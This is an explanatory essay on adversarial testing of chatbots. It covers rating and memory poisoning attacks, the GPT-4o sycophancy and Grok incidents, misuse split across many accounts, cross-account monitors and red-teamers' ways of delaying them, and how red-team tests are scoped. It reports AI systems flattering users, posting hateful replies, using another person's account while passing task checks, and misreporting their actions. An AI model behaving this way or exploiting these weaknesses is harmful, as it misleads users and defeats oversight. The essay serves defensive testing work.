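| Replies in public threads | With the next reply in the thread | Everyone who reads the thread | Delete the reply, though copies may remain |

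Training is usually the slowest way for users to change what a chatbot says to others, but it reaches the most people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or about one every ten weeks. Developers can inspect the data between updates. A bot that learned while it chatted, as Microsoft intended Tay to do, would leave no time for this.

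*Layer of Truth* (2025) tested the effect of continuing a model's training on text that contains false statements. When 10% of the text was poisoned (deliberately false), the models preferred the false version in 5–9% of cases, but at 50% they did so in 27–33%. The changes tended to come abruptly after long stretches with no visible effect, so a developer who checked early in training might have seen no change.

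Users can change what a chatbot says to others much faster when it has a shared memory. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o in a system that answers questions about hospital records and in one that assists a team on Slack. An earlier user's harmless habit, such as taking "last year" to mean the past twelve months, changed a later user's result in 57–71% of runs. The researchers chose habits that could mislead and paired them with related tasks, so these percentages don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

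An attacker can exploit the same mechanism on purpose. In Dong, Xu and colleagues' *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), an attacker with only ordinary user access got harmful records into a shared memory in 98.2% of attempts. On average, 76.8% of the attacks then distorted the system's reasoning for the intended victim. The systems ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old, and the attack depends on all users sharing one memory. Deleting the harmful record may not be enough, because contamination can also spread to shared files and other tools (*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, 2026).

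If a bot searches public posts before it answers, someone can influence its replies without ever messaging it. An expert quoted in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) thinks that using live information from the internet makes chatbots riskier. In a public thread, the bot's own replies add to the problem. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) describes how each message the model writes becomes part of the input for its next one.

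### How ratings can carry a false claim into a model

Many chatbots let users give each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Developers can use these ratings in training to make replies that users liked more likely and replies they disliked less likely. Because replies vary, a user can wait for one that contains a false claim and approve it, even though he can't write the replies himself. Training changes the whole model, so the claim may then appear in answers to other people, even if they word their questions differently.

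Suppose the shop's bot, when asked about a certain kettle, wrongly says 5% of the time that it is safe to boil dry, which is odds of 1 to 19. If each approving rating of that answer raised the odds by 1.5%, 200 ratings would multiply them by 1.015²⁰⁰, or about 20, and the bot would give the wrong answer about half the time. Real training doesn't move in equal steps like this, but the example shows why 10,000 honest ratings of replies about refunds may not protect the bot, since they do little to lower the odds of a false answer about kettles.

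In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of attack on small open models. Their main results are for Zephyr-7B-beta, which has about seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained it on 2,000 rated replies, with 10% poisoned and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. Some of the poisoned replies described an invented animal, the wag, as real.

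The team first tested an attacker who could put false replies directly into the training data. After training, the model chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of answers to open questions. Members of the public can't add replies directly, so these figures are an upper bound on what they could achieve.

The team then simulated a user who could only send requests and rate the replies. Before the attack, the model chose the false claim 5% of the time in multiple-choice questions about the invented animals. After it, the model did so 51% or 65% of the time, depending on how the user worded the requests. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general ability, stayed at around 60%, so a routine check of that kind would not have revealed the attack.

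The attack did much worse on open questions, which are closer to what real users ask. With up to 5,000 training examples, as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its old answers about invented animals and financial news. In a preliminary experiment with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave the false claim 16% of the time. The attack more easily encouraged something the model could already do. With the original 2,000 examples, an attack that favoured an insecure way of writing code led the model to use it in 60% of answers to open coding tasks.

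Hillel and colleagues also tried a second training method. They called its effects comparable, but the effects look much weaker. They report 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open ones, though the 11% may be a rate or an increase.

Most worryingly, when Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned examples of false financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news in 73% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 34% without any poisoned examples. They conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. If that held at any scale, a large company's huge volume of ratings would offer little protection.

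The study doesn't show that this holds at every scale. The researchers did not train a large commercial model or mix 100 false ratings with ten million honest ones. They used GPT-5 only to check that suitable requests would draw both true and false replies from a stronger model. Companies may also discard suspicious ratings, limit each account's influence, or give ratings little weight relative to other signals. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that they could not evaluate these private safeguards.

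### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it later withdrew, is evidence that user ratings can help change a large commercial model for everyone. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal, which is a score that training tries to raise. In OpenAI's early assessment, these ratings sometimes favoured agreeable replies, and the update's changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. In its first post about the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

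Ratings probably also made the failure harder to catch. The trial that encouraged OpenAI to release the update measured users' approval partly by their ratings. If people tend to reward flattery, a more flattering version will score better in a trial that relies on their ratings. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, but this failure didn't require malicious users.

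OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A great many users seem to have pushed the model towards flattery through their ratings, without coordinating or meaning to. The case shows that ratings can influence what everyone gets, and that a large company's checks may not stop the result. It doesn't show that a few hundred ratings could put a false claim into ChatGPT, since a group of pranksters would struggle to match the number of users involved here. But a deliberate attack with a narrow aim might take longer to notice, because a lie about one brand of kettle would appear only when someone asked about it, whereas flattery can turn up in any conversation.

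### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X. CBS News reported that Grok insinuated something about a woman's surname in one post and, when users asked what it meant, said that people with such surnames, "often Jewish", kept turning up in extreme activism. The account that prompted the exchange was probably fake, according to The Daily Dot. Attention to the exchange led other people to post more examples of strange replies.

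xAI later blamed a software update that had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported. The update had mistakenly added old instructions, one of which told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, xAI said this made Grok pick up and strengthen whatever bias users had already brought into a thread, hate speech included. The update was active for 16 hours, and xAI said that the underlying language model was not at fault.

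Other users' posts were probably only part of the cause. The old instructions also told Grok not to be afraid of offending people. The Decoder points to a line in Grok's published system prompt that told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI removed that line the same day. The Daily Dot mentions strange replies dating back to 5 July, two days before the update that xAI blamed. PolitiFact quotes Musk's explanation that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which suggests that some people got such replies by asking for them.

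The incident could have happened without anyone planning it, but a deliberate attacker could exploit the same weakness with little effort. One hostile post at the start of a thread might be enough, and it would take effect in the bot's next reply. The attacker wouldn't need a thousand accounts or have to wait for the next round of training. But the attack would reach only the people who read that thread or saw a copy of it, whereas a successful attack through ratings could reach every user.

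xAI said that it normally red-teams Grok with a range of simulated X users before release, but not whether it had done so for this update. Afterwards it tested Grok again on the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies. On the day itself, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), xAI credited X's millions of users with helping it to find problems quickly. By then, of course, the replies were already public.

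### What a fresh session misses

Testing a chatbot only in fresh, isolated sessions misses this kind of abuse, because those sessions contain no notes from other customers and no hostile threads for the bot to imitate. Yang and colleagues therefore run the later user's task twice, once with the earlier user's record and once without it, as in a fresh session, and check whether the record causes a harmful change.

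Once training on user ratings has made a model flattering or taught it a false claim, a tester can find this in a fresh session by asking the right question. But the session won't show her how users could cause such changes through their ratings. If the shop tests its bot in March and collects ratings in April, a clean result in March is no evidence about how those ratings will affect the version it trains in June.

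The scope should list the bot's forms of shared state, and each test of them needs at least two users, one who changes something and one who gets a reply. Testers also have to check what happened to both users. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, in a simulated world where 99 people had accounts with shops and other services. In 29 runs, an agent passed the official check of its task while acting in the wrong person's account. In one of them, it bought the earphones the user wanted with someone else's saved card.

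### Are such failures rare?

A developer could object that these failures are too rare to justify much testing. It can filter what its chatbot saves, review ratings before training on them, and rely on ordinary feedback to outweigh any abuse that gets through.

There is some evidence for this. So and colleagues pooled past logins from all 99 people in one memory. For 84.7% of the services that tasks required, the records the system fetched included another person's login, but the agents rarely used one. With records fetched in the normal way, one recent model used another person's login in none of 60 tasks, or in 3 of 60 when the notes were worded as facts about the current user. Filtering can also work: when Yang and colleagues had a model clean each message before saving it, the share of runs with harmful changes in the Slack system fell from 57% to 6%.

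These good results depend on the circumstances. When So and colleagues replaced the user's login with a single one belonging to someone else and presented it as his, seven models used it in 80–94% of runs. On one set of hospital records, where the saved material included program code, cleaning reduced harmful changes only from 71% to 33%. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), agents sometimes applied other people's preferences even when seven of the memory's ten places were reserved for the current user's.

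Even a rare failure can affect many people. Suppose one in 50,000 conversations with the shop's bot leaves a harmful note, and a filter catches 95% of those notes. A million conversations would produce 20 harmful notes, and one would get past the filter. Even though the filter worked as well as promised, the bot could use that note in replies to 3,000 customers before anyone deleted it.

Delay helps only if someone uses the time to look for the right problem, as the GPT-4o update showed. It doesn't prevent abuse through memories and public threads, which can affect the chatbot's replies without any training.

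Removing shared state that the bot doesn't need is safer. When So and colleagues named the owner in each saved login, their agents' misuse of logins fell from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs, but only a separate memory for each user kept other people's logins out of view altogether. If the shop separates its customers' memories and doesn't train on their conversations or ratings, it can leave those three forms out of the scope and record why. Its public comments page has to stay in scope, because the bot often needs to read other people's comments to understand the one it is answering.

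## Misuse divided among accounts

An operator or an organised group can divide a harmful task among several accounts to get it past a filter that judges one conversation at a time. Giving each customer a separate memory doesn't prevent this, although it does stop one customer's notes from reaching another.

### What one conversation cannot show

Suppose an office requires a manager's approval for any purchase above $500. An employee who wants a $1,200 armchair persuades the seller to send three $400 bills, each for "office furniture". The clerk who pays them sees one bill at a time. Even a cleverer clerk couldn't tell one of these bills from a bill for a $400 desk, so she could only pay all such bills or refuse them all. To catch the employee, she has to add up the bills, which requires knowing which ones belong together. If two colleagues submit the other bills for him, adding up each person's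 purchases won't catch him.

The kitchen shop could have the same problem. Suppose its bot gives a $10 voucher to any customer who reports a chipped mug, once per account and without asking for proof. A man with forty accounts can collect $400. Each of his conversations is short and polite, and may match an honest customer's word for word, so training the bot to refuse him would make it refuse the honest customer too.

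The shop can combine weak signs into strong evidence. Suppose the odds are 1 to 10,000 that a group of accounts belongs to a cheat, and each account complains about the same blue mug. A cheat is twice as likely as an honest customer to make this complaint. One complaint raises the odds to only 2 to 10,000, but twenty multiply the original odds by 2²⁰, or about a million, and bring them to about 105 to 1. This assumes that honest customers complain independently of one another, and they may not.

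### An espionage operation in small tasks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real case of divided misuse. The company says a Chinese state-sponsored group used its Claude coding tool against about thirty organisations and broke into "a handful" of them. The attackers claimed to be doing defensive security work and gave Claude technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. The company then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

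The report says that the attackers spread the tasks over many sessions and several copies of Claude, but it doesn't say how they divided them among accounts. The case shows that single requests can hide a harmful purpose, but it is weaker evidence that attackers hide one by switching accounts.

Nearly everything known about the operation comes from Anthropic, which named no victims. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its shorter public summary, changing thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. An outsider could have noticed the mistake only by comparing the summary with Anthropic's full report.

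Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the same way of working has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. It also warns that its cases are the most notable ones, not typical misuse, so they don't show how common misuse divided among accounts is.

### Networks of fraudulent accounts

Distillation means training one model on the replies of a stronger one. Companies routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors to distil Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One network that resold access to Claude ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated requests from other customers.

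The post includes an approximate example of the prompts, a request for careful data analysis that any office worker might send. Anthropic says it recognised the pattern because hundreds of accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

The February figures average about 670 exchanges per account. Anthropic doesn't give the period, but a busy programmer might well send that many in a few months. A larger campaign used each account more heavily. According to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba. At its peak, this campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. A daily limit of 50 exchanges per account would have stopped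 most of that traffic, unless the operators had opened about 60,000 accounts.

Anthropic can count its own accounts and exchanges better than anyone else, but it had to infer who was behind them. It relied on network addresses, details attached to requests and, in some cases, confirmation from unnamed industry partners. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that OpenAI had earlier accused DeepSeek of distillation, which makes Anthropic's claim more plausible but doesn't confirm its figures. Semafor also notes that Anthropic has long favoured export restrictions to slow China's AI progress. The February post uses the campaigns to argue for such restrictions, so the company has an interest in their appearing serious. None of these reports mentions an outside check of Anthropic's logs.

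In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported that early evidence suggests new methods cut the data distillers harvest by about 90 to 99%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists several measures, including controls on how Claude's written reasoning moves between accounts, a filter for extraction attempts, account bans and usage caps. The reported reduction doesn't show how much each measure contributed. Anthropic can measure only the harvesting it recognises, so the true reduction is smaller if some distillers have learned to go unnoticed.

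### Judging a user's whole history

A developer can start by examining everything one user has sent. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested this on simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 requests. Their defence scores how suspicious each request is and keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious. A language model then reads these together and decides whether to block the user. Keeping the most suspicious requests works better than keeping the latest ones, because a long run of harmless requests can't push the suspicious ones out.

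The gains from judging whole users instead of single requests depended on the model doing the judging. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a small model's score rose from 0.76 to 0.79, while a larger model's rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Users who mixed in many harmless requests could still cause a sharp rise in false alarms.

All of this requires the developer to know which requests come from the same person. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that people can switch accounts, but argue that switching takes effort and money and may itself look odd. They suggest that developers make throwaway identities harder to get, perhaps through stronger identity or payment checks. The network of 20,000 accounts suggests that the effort and expense don't deter a well-funded company, though they may deter a man trying to get mug vouchers.

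### Comparing accounts with one another

Cross-account monitoring looks for misuse in the combined activity of several accounts, so it doesn't need to know who owns them. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built such a monitor for cybersecurity misuse. They first found that an ordinary monitor caught misuse divided among accounts only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

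Their monitor gives each new request a suspicion score and converts its text into numbers that represent its meaning, which it uses to group the request with similar ones from any account. If the request looks suspicious, or its group has collected enough moderately suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious items together and allows or refuses the request. Most requests never reach this step, so the monitor adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

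The team tested it on 50 divided tasks hidden in simulated traffic and repeated the test five times with fresh harmless conversations. The table compares it with a monitor that uses the same language model but judges each conversation separately.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Divided tasks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Separate | 75.0% | 2.72% |
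| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Separate | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Separate | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 85.0% | 4.30% |

A monitor counts as having caught a task if it refuses any harmful request in it, so part of the task may already be done when it is caught. Cross-account monitoring also caught tasks about 30% earlier. In the larger simulation, the team's measure of time to detection fell from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4.

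Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The few settings in the table don't show this clearly, but they do show that detection gets harder. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the cross-account monitor could catch about 85% of the tasks while refusing roughly 3% of harmless conversations, and with a hundred it had to refuse 4.30%. A large public chatbot probably has far more than a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, so these results may overstate how well the method would work there.

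Six red-teamers then attacked the monitor for two months. They could see its scores and groupings, and made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names. They found ways to delay its review and identified causes of false alarms, and the team used these findings to improve it. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reuse variations of the same attack in different sessions and accounts. It might therefore help against a crowd that copies a successful message, but the team didn't test this. The team says the monitor does not solve the problem, since someone who works hard enough at disguise can still complete part of a task.

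### A class with one assignment

Innocent people also send similar requests at the same time. If a factory ships a bad batch of blue mugs, forty honest customers may report chips in the same week. A shop that treated each report as independent evidence, doubling the odds of fraud each time, would multiply those odds by 2⁴⁰ and conclude, at more than 100 million to 1, that a cheat was responsible. But the reports have a common cause, so after the first few, each one adds little evidence of fraud.

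A security class whose thirty students all ask for help with the same exercise could trigger a monitor like that of Brown and colleagues. Its instructions treat repeated offensive steps in different sessions as strong evidence of misuse, and state that the policy is deliberately strict and can block legitimate defensive work. The harmless traffic in the simulation came from records of coding agents and web chats, and the paper reports no trial on a group of innocent people working on the same security exercise. Such a class could have a much higher rate of wrongful refusals than the average user.

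Even a low false-positive rate affects many people. In a simulation with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, refusing 1.47% of the harmless ones means turning away about 400, which is more than all the harmful conversations. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports Anthropic's claim that its system against distillation has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. In the simulation, that rate would mean refusing at most 27 harmless conversations. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because recognising attempts to copy a model may be much easier than telling a security student from a burglar.

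The response to an alert matters as much as the rate. Banning thirty students just before a deadline does far more harm than asking them to wait while an employee checks with their teacher. The shop could pause automatic vouchers for blue mugs and ask for a photograph of the damage, which would take an honest customer a minute.

### Privacy and identity checks

To compare accounts, a developer has to keep users' conversations and check them against each other. Most of these users have done nothing wrong. Someone who asks a general chatbot about an illness or a violent husband may accept software checking her message once, but object to the developer keeping it for later comparison.

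The same records can also identify people. Anthropic said in February that it had traced some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* cites an X user who took this as an admission that the company can identify its users fairly easily. The objection is fair, even if the tracing was justified in this case, because the evidence came from details such as network addresses and payments, which honest customers leave behind too.

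A developer can reduce the intrusion by deleting records sooner, storing only suspicious requests, and letting employees read them only after an alert. Each of these measures makes misuse harder to detect. If the shop deletes its records after a week, it can't link the vouchers of a man who claims one every two weeks, though at that pace he would need about a year and a half to collect all forty.

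Identity checks shift the burden to sign-up. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because people setting up fraudulent accounts had exploited these most often, so honest students and researchers now have more to prove. Sign-up checks also don't stop someone who steals access from a verified customer. In its September report, Anthropic describes criminals who used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

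It seems reasonable to ask for more proof only where an account can do more damage. The shop can require an order number before issuing a voucher, but no proof from a visitor who wants to know whether a pan works on an induction hob. A developer whose chatbot can carry out long technical tasks has a better case for checking identities, at least for those tasks.

### Accounts as part of the system under test

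If the shop guards against voucher fraud with a sign-up check, a limit per account and an employee who reads alerts, testing only the bot leaves out most of the protection. The scope should therefore include the account rules and the monitoring. It should also state how many accounts a tester may open and whether he has to open them through the public sign-up page. If the shop gives him forty accounts, he can't discover that the page would have blocked him after three.

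The result should include how much a tester obtained before someone stopped him. Suppose the monitor raises an alert on Friday after the tester has obtained twelve vouchers, but the employee doesn't read it until Monday, when the tester has all forty. The shop would lose $400 instead of $120, even though the software worked.

The monitor also needs realistic traffic during the test. Brown and colleagues gave their red-teamers separate copies of the monitor so that the attacks wouldn't disturb anyone else. But forty complaints about mugs stand out in an otherwise empty copy. The shop can add recorded or invented conversations from ordinary customers, including a week in which a bad batch of mugs really does arrive. It can then count how many honest customers lose their vouchers.

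A kitchen shop cannot test for some kinds of divided misuse, and it can reasonably leave misuse that spans several companies out of its scope. Someone can send parts of a task to chatbots from different companies, so that no single company has all the parts. Anthropic therefore shares technical signs of distillation with other developers and cloud providers, which may help with detection but also spreads information about users more widely.

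## How an adversarial test is designed

When the kitchen shop scopes the test, it has to decide nine things, from which version of the bot testers attack to what the shop publishes afterwards. A poor choice about any of them can make the bot look safer than it is, usually without anyone meaning to mislead.

### Version and settings

A chatbot often changes until the day of release, so a developer has to choose between testing early and testing the finished product. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* describes this trade-off. Testing an early model without safeguards shows developers its dangerous abilities while they still have time to plan for them. A late version with all its safeguards is closer to the product, but may still lack the live system's monitoring and enforcement. The complete system is available to test only after release, when the public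 is already using it.

Test settings, such as whether safeguards are on, can change a result as much as a new model does. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, the model did somewhat better than its predecessor on most cybersecurity tests without safeguards, but about as well with them.

The shop would overestimate its bot's safety if it tested the bot with a strict filter and then loosened the filter before launch because customers complained. The tester's account can cause a similar error. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026, refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers high-risk. A tester who attacks such a system for a week may get his account flagged. The system will then refuse more of his requests than it would from an abuser with a new account,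 so the scope should record the account's status along with the filters, tools and system prompt.

### Starting from harms or from features

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start from the harm a failure could cause and work backwards to how an abuser might bring it about. They argue that this makes the findings more likely to concern real risks. The same model may help a novelist in one product and summarise patients' records in another, where its mistakes are much more dangerous. A developer with little time for testing also needs to know which failures would be worst before testing starts.

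But a list of harms contains only what somebody has already thought of. OpenAI's outside testers found that GPT-4o, when using its speech feature, sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Few people would have put that on a list of harms for a chatbot.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use both approaches in *GreyZone*. They built 46 test scenarios around ten open-source applications, looking at who uses each one and what each person may see or do. In an online shop, for example, an assistant reads product reviews for a customer and can send email. Outside sellers may write reviews but have no right to see the customer's orders, so one forbidden outcome is the assistant emailing those orders to a seller. A list of harms might have included "privacy", but someone had to examine the features to see how a review could lead to a leak.

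The kitchen shop should probably let harms decide how it divides its hours, and let features decide where its testers look.

An adversarial test needs a written definition of what counts as a violation. After a test, OpenAI's staff decide whether an existing policy covers each example and, if none does, whether to write one. A developer that counts only violations of its existing rules will undercount harmful replies. For example, if its policy bans only slurs, a cruel insult without a slur passes. The test also needs harmless requests, because a bot that refused everything would otherwise pass. One of Anthropic's system cards therefore has separate evaluations for requests that break its rules and for benign ones.

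### Realistic attackers or the worst case

Most abusers use simple methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study of 100 web pages, possibly designed to fool an automatic fraud detector, whose makers had relied on simple visual changes. They also observe that handwritten jailbreaks circulate on forums much more widely than those that researchers compute from a model's internals. If the shop's testers assume that an attacker has access to those internals, they will spend their hours on attacks that hardly anyone will try.

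The argument for testing against a worst-case attacker is that abusers' tools keep improving, and a bot that withstands a stronger attacker than it is likely to face should also withstand weaker ones. Strong automated attackers are also becoming easier to run. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study of three Anthropic models, used freely available models that don't refuse harmful requests to generate its attacks, with no human expert involved.

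*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained by having it play against defending models. The attacker earned a reward when it caused a genuine failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting while completing their original task. The threat model is narrow and explicit, allowing the attacker to alter only one thing that the defender reads, such as a web page, or a few unimportant files. Automatic checks reject attacks that break these rules.

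GPT-Red has more information than most abusers would. It can try its attack on the defender a limited number of times, and it sometimes has access to the defender's full reasoning and the probability of each token in its reply. But it has had less training on long conversations, images and requests for forbidden content. A developer that tested only with GPT-Red would learn a lot about how well its chatbot resists planted instructions, but much less about whether a prankster could get it to produce a slur. The developer would overstate its product's safety if it cited GPT-Red's failed attacks as evidence that pranksters would fail too.

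Finding no failures is most informative when the attacker is strong, while a failure matters most if even a weak attacker can cause it. If a teenager gets a slur out of a shop's chatbot in five minutes, the shop can't dismiss the test as unrealistic. If an attacker with access to the model's internals needs a week, the shop may reasonably decide that nobody will bother. The shop might use the strongest attackers to test access to customers' addresses and the refund tool, where one success does lasting harm, and realistic ones to test for rudeness. Even then, an automated attacker lacks personal knowledge that a real one may have, such as a former husband who knows a customer's birthday.

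### Entry points

Testers can miss a serious failure if they test only the chat window. Zhou and colleagues' scenarios place hostile text in emails, group chats, invoices, product reviews and the picture from a home camera. In one scenario, a confidential memo belongs to an AI agent that the attacker cannot contact, but the attacker can message a second agent that can contact the first. In a trial, the second agent fetched the memo's contents and posted them to the group. Testing either agent alone might have missed this leak.

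Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attack that works on a model alone may fail against the finished product. In one of their operations, the testers extracted users' private data by combining several techniques, none of which would have been enough alone.

The interface testers use also matters. OpenAI gives some testers API access, which lets them send many requests quickly, and gives others the product the public will use. If the kitchen shop's testers have only API access, they won't see the other customers' comments that the bot reads before it answers in public.

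### People or automated attackers

Human testers can recognise a harm that nobody has defined. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models were good enough at spotting hate speech but less reliable in medicine or cybersecurity, so the researchers called in specialists for those subjects. They are also working with psychologists and doctors on guidelines for testing how a chatbot treats someone in distress. A team without such expertise can miss that a confident answer is dangerous, and so make an unsafe product look safe.

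OpenAI chooses its outside testers to suit the product. For GPT-4 it prioritized fields such as natural science and cybersecurity, and for the image generator DALL-E 3 it prioritized misinformation and bias in pictures. It also argues that outsiders reduce real or apparent conflicts of interest. But outsiders may have interests of their own, because early access to a model can give them an advantage in research or business.

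Software can send far more requests than people can and repeat each one to measure how often it works. Using it also exposes people to less disturbing material. When Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red scenarios from a 2025 public contest, it succeeded in more of them than the human contestants had. They caution that this doesn't show GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may find scenarios or types of attack that it would miss. The contest's organisers had already chosen the scenarios, so the comparison didn't test skill at deciding what to attack.

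This suggests a division of labour, which OpenAI used for DALL-E 3. Human testers explored freely and found gaps, for instance in the handling of misleading images. A language model then wrote many more requests like theirs, and an automatic classifier checked how the system handled them. A small shop can do the same on a modest scale, but it would be a mistake to begin with the software, because an automated attacker that starts from the shop's list of harms will test those thoroughly and may never find others.

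### Stopping too soon

The scope has to state how long testers may pursue each attempt, as well as the number of attempts. In *AMT-X*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) studied automated attacks that develop over a long conversation. The attacker succeeded in about 29–36% of cases when they stopped it in the early stages, and in 97.6% when they let it continue.

Franco's results seem to conflict with those of Shen and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Franco's attacker mainly rewrote a single request, and most successes came within one or two revisions. Shen and colleagues' attacker built up a conversation. A developer that sets a short limit because rewording soon stops helping may therefore miss what a patient user can do through a longer conversation.

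When a red-teaming test finds no failures, either the chatbot was robust or the testers were poor. Zhou and colleagues designed GreyZone to separate these explanations by evaluating the automated red-teaming services that developers use. Every service is given the same application, starting state, security policy, goal and limits, and an independent check decides whether the service reached the goal. Failed deliveries and timeouts count as errors, not as evidence that the application resisted an attack.

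Of the four connected services, only Promptfoo has been tried, and only in two cases, which is too few to show which service is best. Against a coding assistant, Promptfoo used all ten permitted messages without obtaining a secret key. Against the office system with the confidential memo, it succeeded with its fifth and last message. With a limit of four messages, the test would have missed that leak.

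Before hiring a contractor, the kitchen shop could similarly give them a copy of its bot with three known weaknesses and count how many they find.

### What counts as a failure, and who decides

Shen and colleagues scored the same attacks on six models under a lenient rule and a strict one. The lenient rule counted an attack as successful if the response contained one essential piece of usable information, and the attacks succeeded in 97.6–100% of cases. The strict rule required complete and practical detail, and they succeeded in 66.7–78.6%. Neither rule suits every harm. Half of a dangerous procedure may be useless to an abuser, but a prankster needs only one sentence of a longer insult for a screenshot. A developer that requires a complete answer in both cases will overstate its bot's safety.

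The choice of judge can change the result even more. Franco had five models from different companies review 6,840 apparent successes, and the share confirmed as harmful ranged from 20.0% to 66.5% depending on the model. In a small sample of replies to one type of attack that all five had called harmful, about a fifth opened with something like a refusal or an educational remark. These replies usually went on to supply what the attacker wanted, but someone who read only the opening would have judged them safe.

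A test of a bot that uses tools needs to check what the bot did as well as what it reported. Zhou and colleagues check records such as sent emails and payments, because an agent may report a disclosure it didn't make or do something harmful that its reply doesn't mention.

### Repair and retest

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend several rounds of attack and repair, because a repair can introduce new risks. If the shop repeats only the attacks that worked before, it won't learn whether new attacks would succeed.

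GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted some sets of attacks much better than others. It resisted all the recorded attacks that people had written for the 2025 contest, so a company that published only that test could truthfully report 100%. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same scenarios, fewer than 4% succeeded. But on collections of especially strong attacks and unfamiliar tasks that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of its training, the model resisted between just over half and 89%.

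Franco's figures suggest that a model can also improve in one respect and get worse in another. Under one kind of attack, the success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.17% for Claude Fable 5 to 5.49% for its successor, Fable 5.1. Under another, the success rate across all requests rose from 0.42% to 7.63%. A team that retested only child safety would have reported an improvement.

### What laboratories publish

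OpenAI's paper on outside testing suggests that developers could disclose which versions they tested and when, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds, and selected examples that influenced decisions. The list omits the hours spent, the number of attempts, what counted as a failure, and any problems the developer didn't fix. Microsoft's paper describes in detail only five cases from more than 80 operations, so a reader can't tell how typical those cases are.

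In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that it used internal and external testers, reran jailbreaks from earlier tests, and ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. It concludes that Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate overview, OpenAI says it drew some difficult requests from real use and others from human red-teaming. These choices are sensible, but the card's summary of its jailbreak tests doesn't give the number of testers, their hours or the attack success rate.

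On its own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. These percentages don't show how many requests the set contained or whether the attackers could revise them after a refusal. If testers chose many of the attacks because they had worked on Sol, that would lower Sol's refusal rate and exaggerate Astra's improvement.

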